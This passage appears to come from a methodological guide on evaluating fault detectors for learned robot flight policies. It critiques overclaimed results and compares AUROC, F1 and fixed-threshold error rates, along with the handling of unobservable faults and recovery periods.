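> The detector caught 44 of the 60 faults, 31 of them within 25 timesteps, and missed 16. The only planned comparison was with the baseline, under the same threshold rule. The baseline also caught 44 faults, with 5 false alarms in 60 clean flights. The matched-time AUROC averaged 0.83 over the three policies, and the null test on clean flights gave 0.66.

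The results still support the claim that the detector catches most dead sensors, at least for policies trained in the same way on this simulated task. The intervals are rough because they come from only three policies and the rates are skewed, but all three policies gave similar results for this fault.

The claim of no false alarms is wrong, because the third policy's detector interrupted a quarter of its clean flights. For stuck engines, the interval covers every possible rate, so the experiment shows little about what to expect from a fourth policy. The new detector beat the baseline only on the first policy, and its advantage disappears when the three policies are combined. Even if it had beaten the baseline on all three, a sign-flip test could not have given a p-value below 0.25.

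The average delay of 9 timesteps covered only the faults the detector caught on the first policy. Over all three policies, the detector caught barely half the faults within 25 timesteps. The original AUROC of 0.94 came from comparing late timesteps with early ones, and the null test shows that drift probably inflated it.

The team could have reported the first policy's results alone if it had planned from the start to deploy that policy. It needs results from new flights because it picked the policy for its good results.

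### Where practice differs

Researchers disagree about which metric to report first. Anjum recommends AUROC as the "metric of record", partly because it doesn't depend on the share of anomalies. In the study behind the draft, three of eight detectors had an F1 of 0.582, exactly what flagging every window would give. Their AUROCs were 0.17–0.22, far below chance, so AUROC showed a failure that F1 did not. This is more an argument against F1 than against error rates in general, because a detector that flags nearly everything has an FPR near 100%, which would have shown the problem just as clearly.

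AUROC values from different studies can also be hard to compare, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. The best detector in Anjum's study had an AUROC of 0.96 on his benchmark, but only 0.33–0.52 on another team's benchmark, which contained different faults.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports error rates and detection times per episode. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting both a summary over all thresholds and the false positive and false negative rates at one fixed threshold. They would set that threshold without using the test anomalies and keep it the same for every test set.

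The metric a paper leads with should depend on its claim. A paper that proposes a new score can reasonably lead with AUROC, while one that recommends a complete alarm system should lead with the FPR and FNR at its threshold.

Papers also differ in how they score faults that a detector can't observe. If the altimeter fails, a detector that reads only the tilt sensor may have nothing to respond to. Anjum allows authors to count the missing alarm as a miss, which measures how well the detector covers all faults, or as correct, which measures how well it does with the data it receives. These choices give different error rates, so authors have to state which one they made and apply it to the whole test set.

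A robot may still be swaying after a fault ends and its motor starts working again, so an alarm during this recovery period is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Anjum recommends leaving the period out of the main results and reporting what share of the remaining data is anomalous. But if a robot has to decide when to resume work, alarms during recovery matter, and a separate false alarm rate for that period would be more useful than leaving it out.
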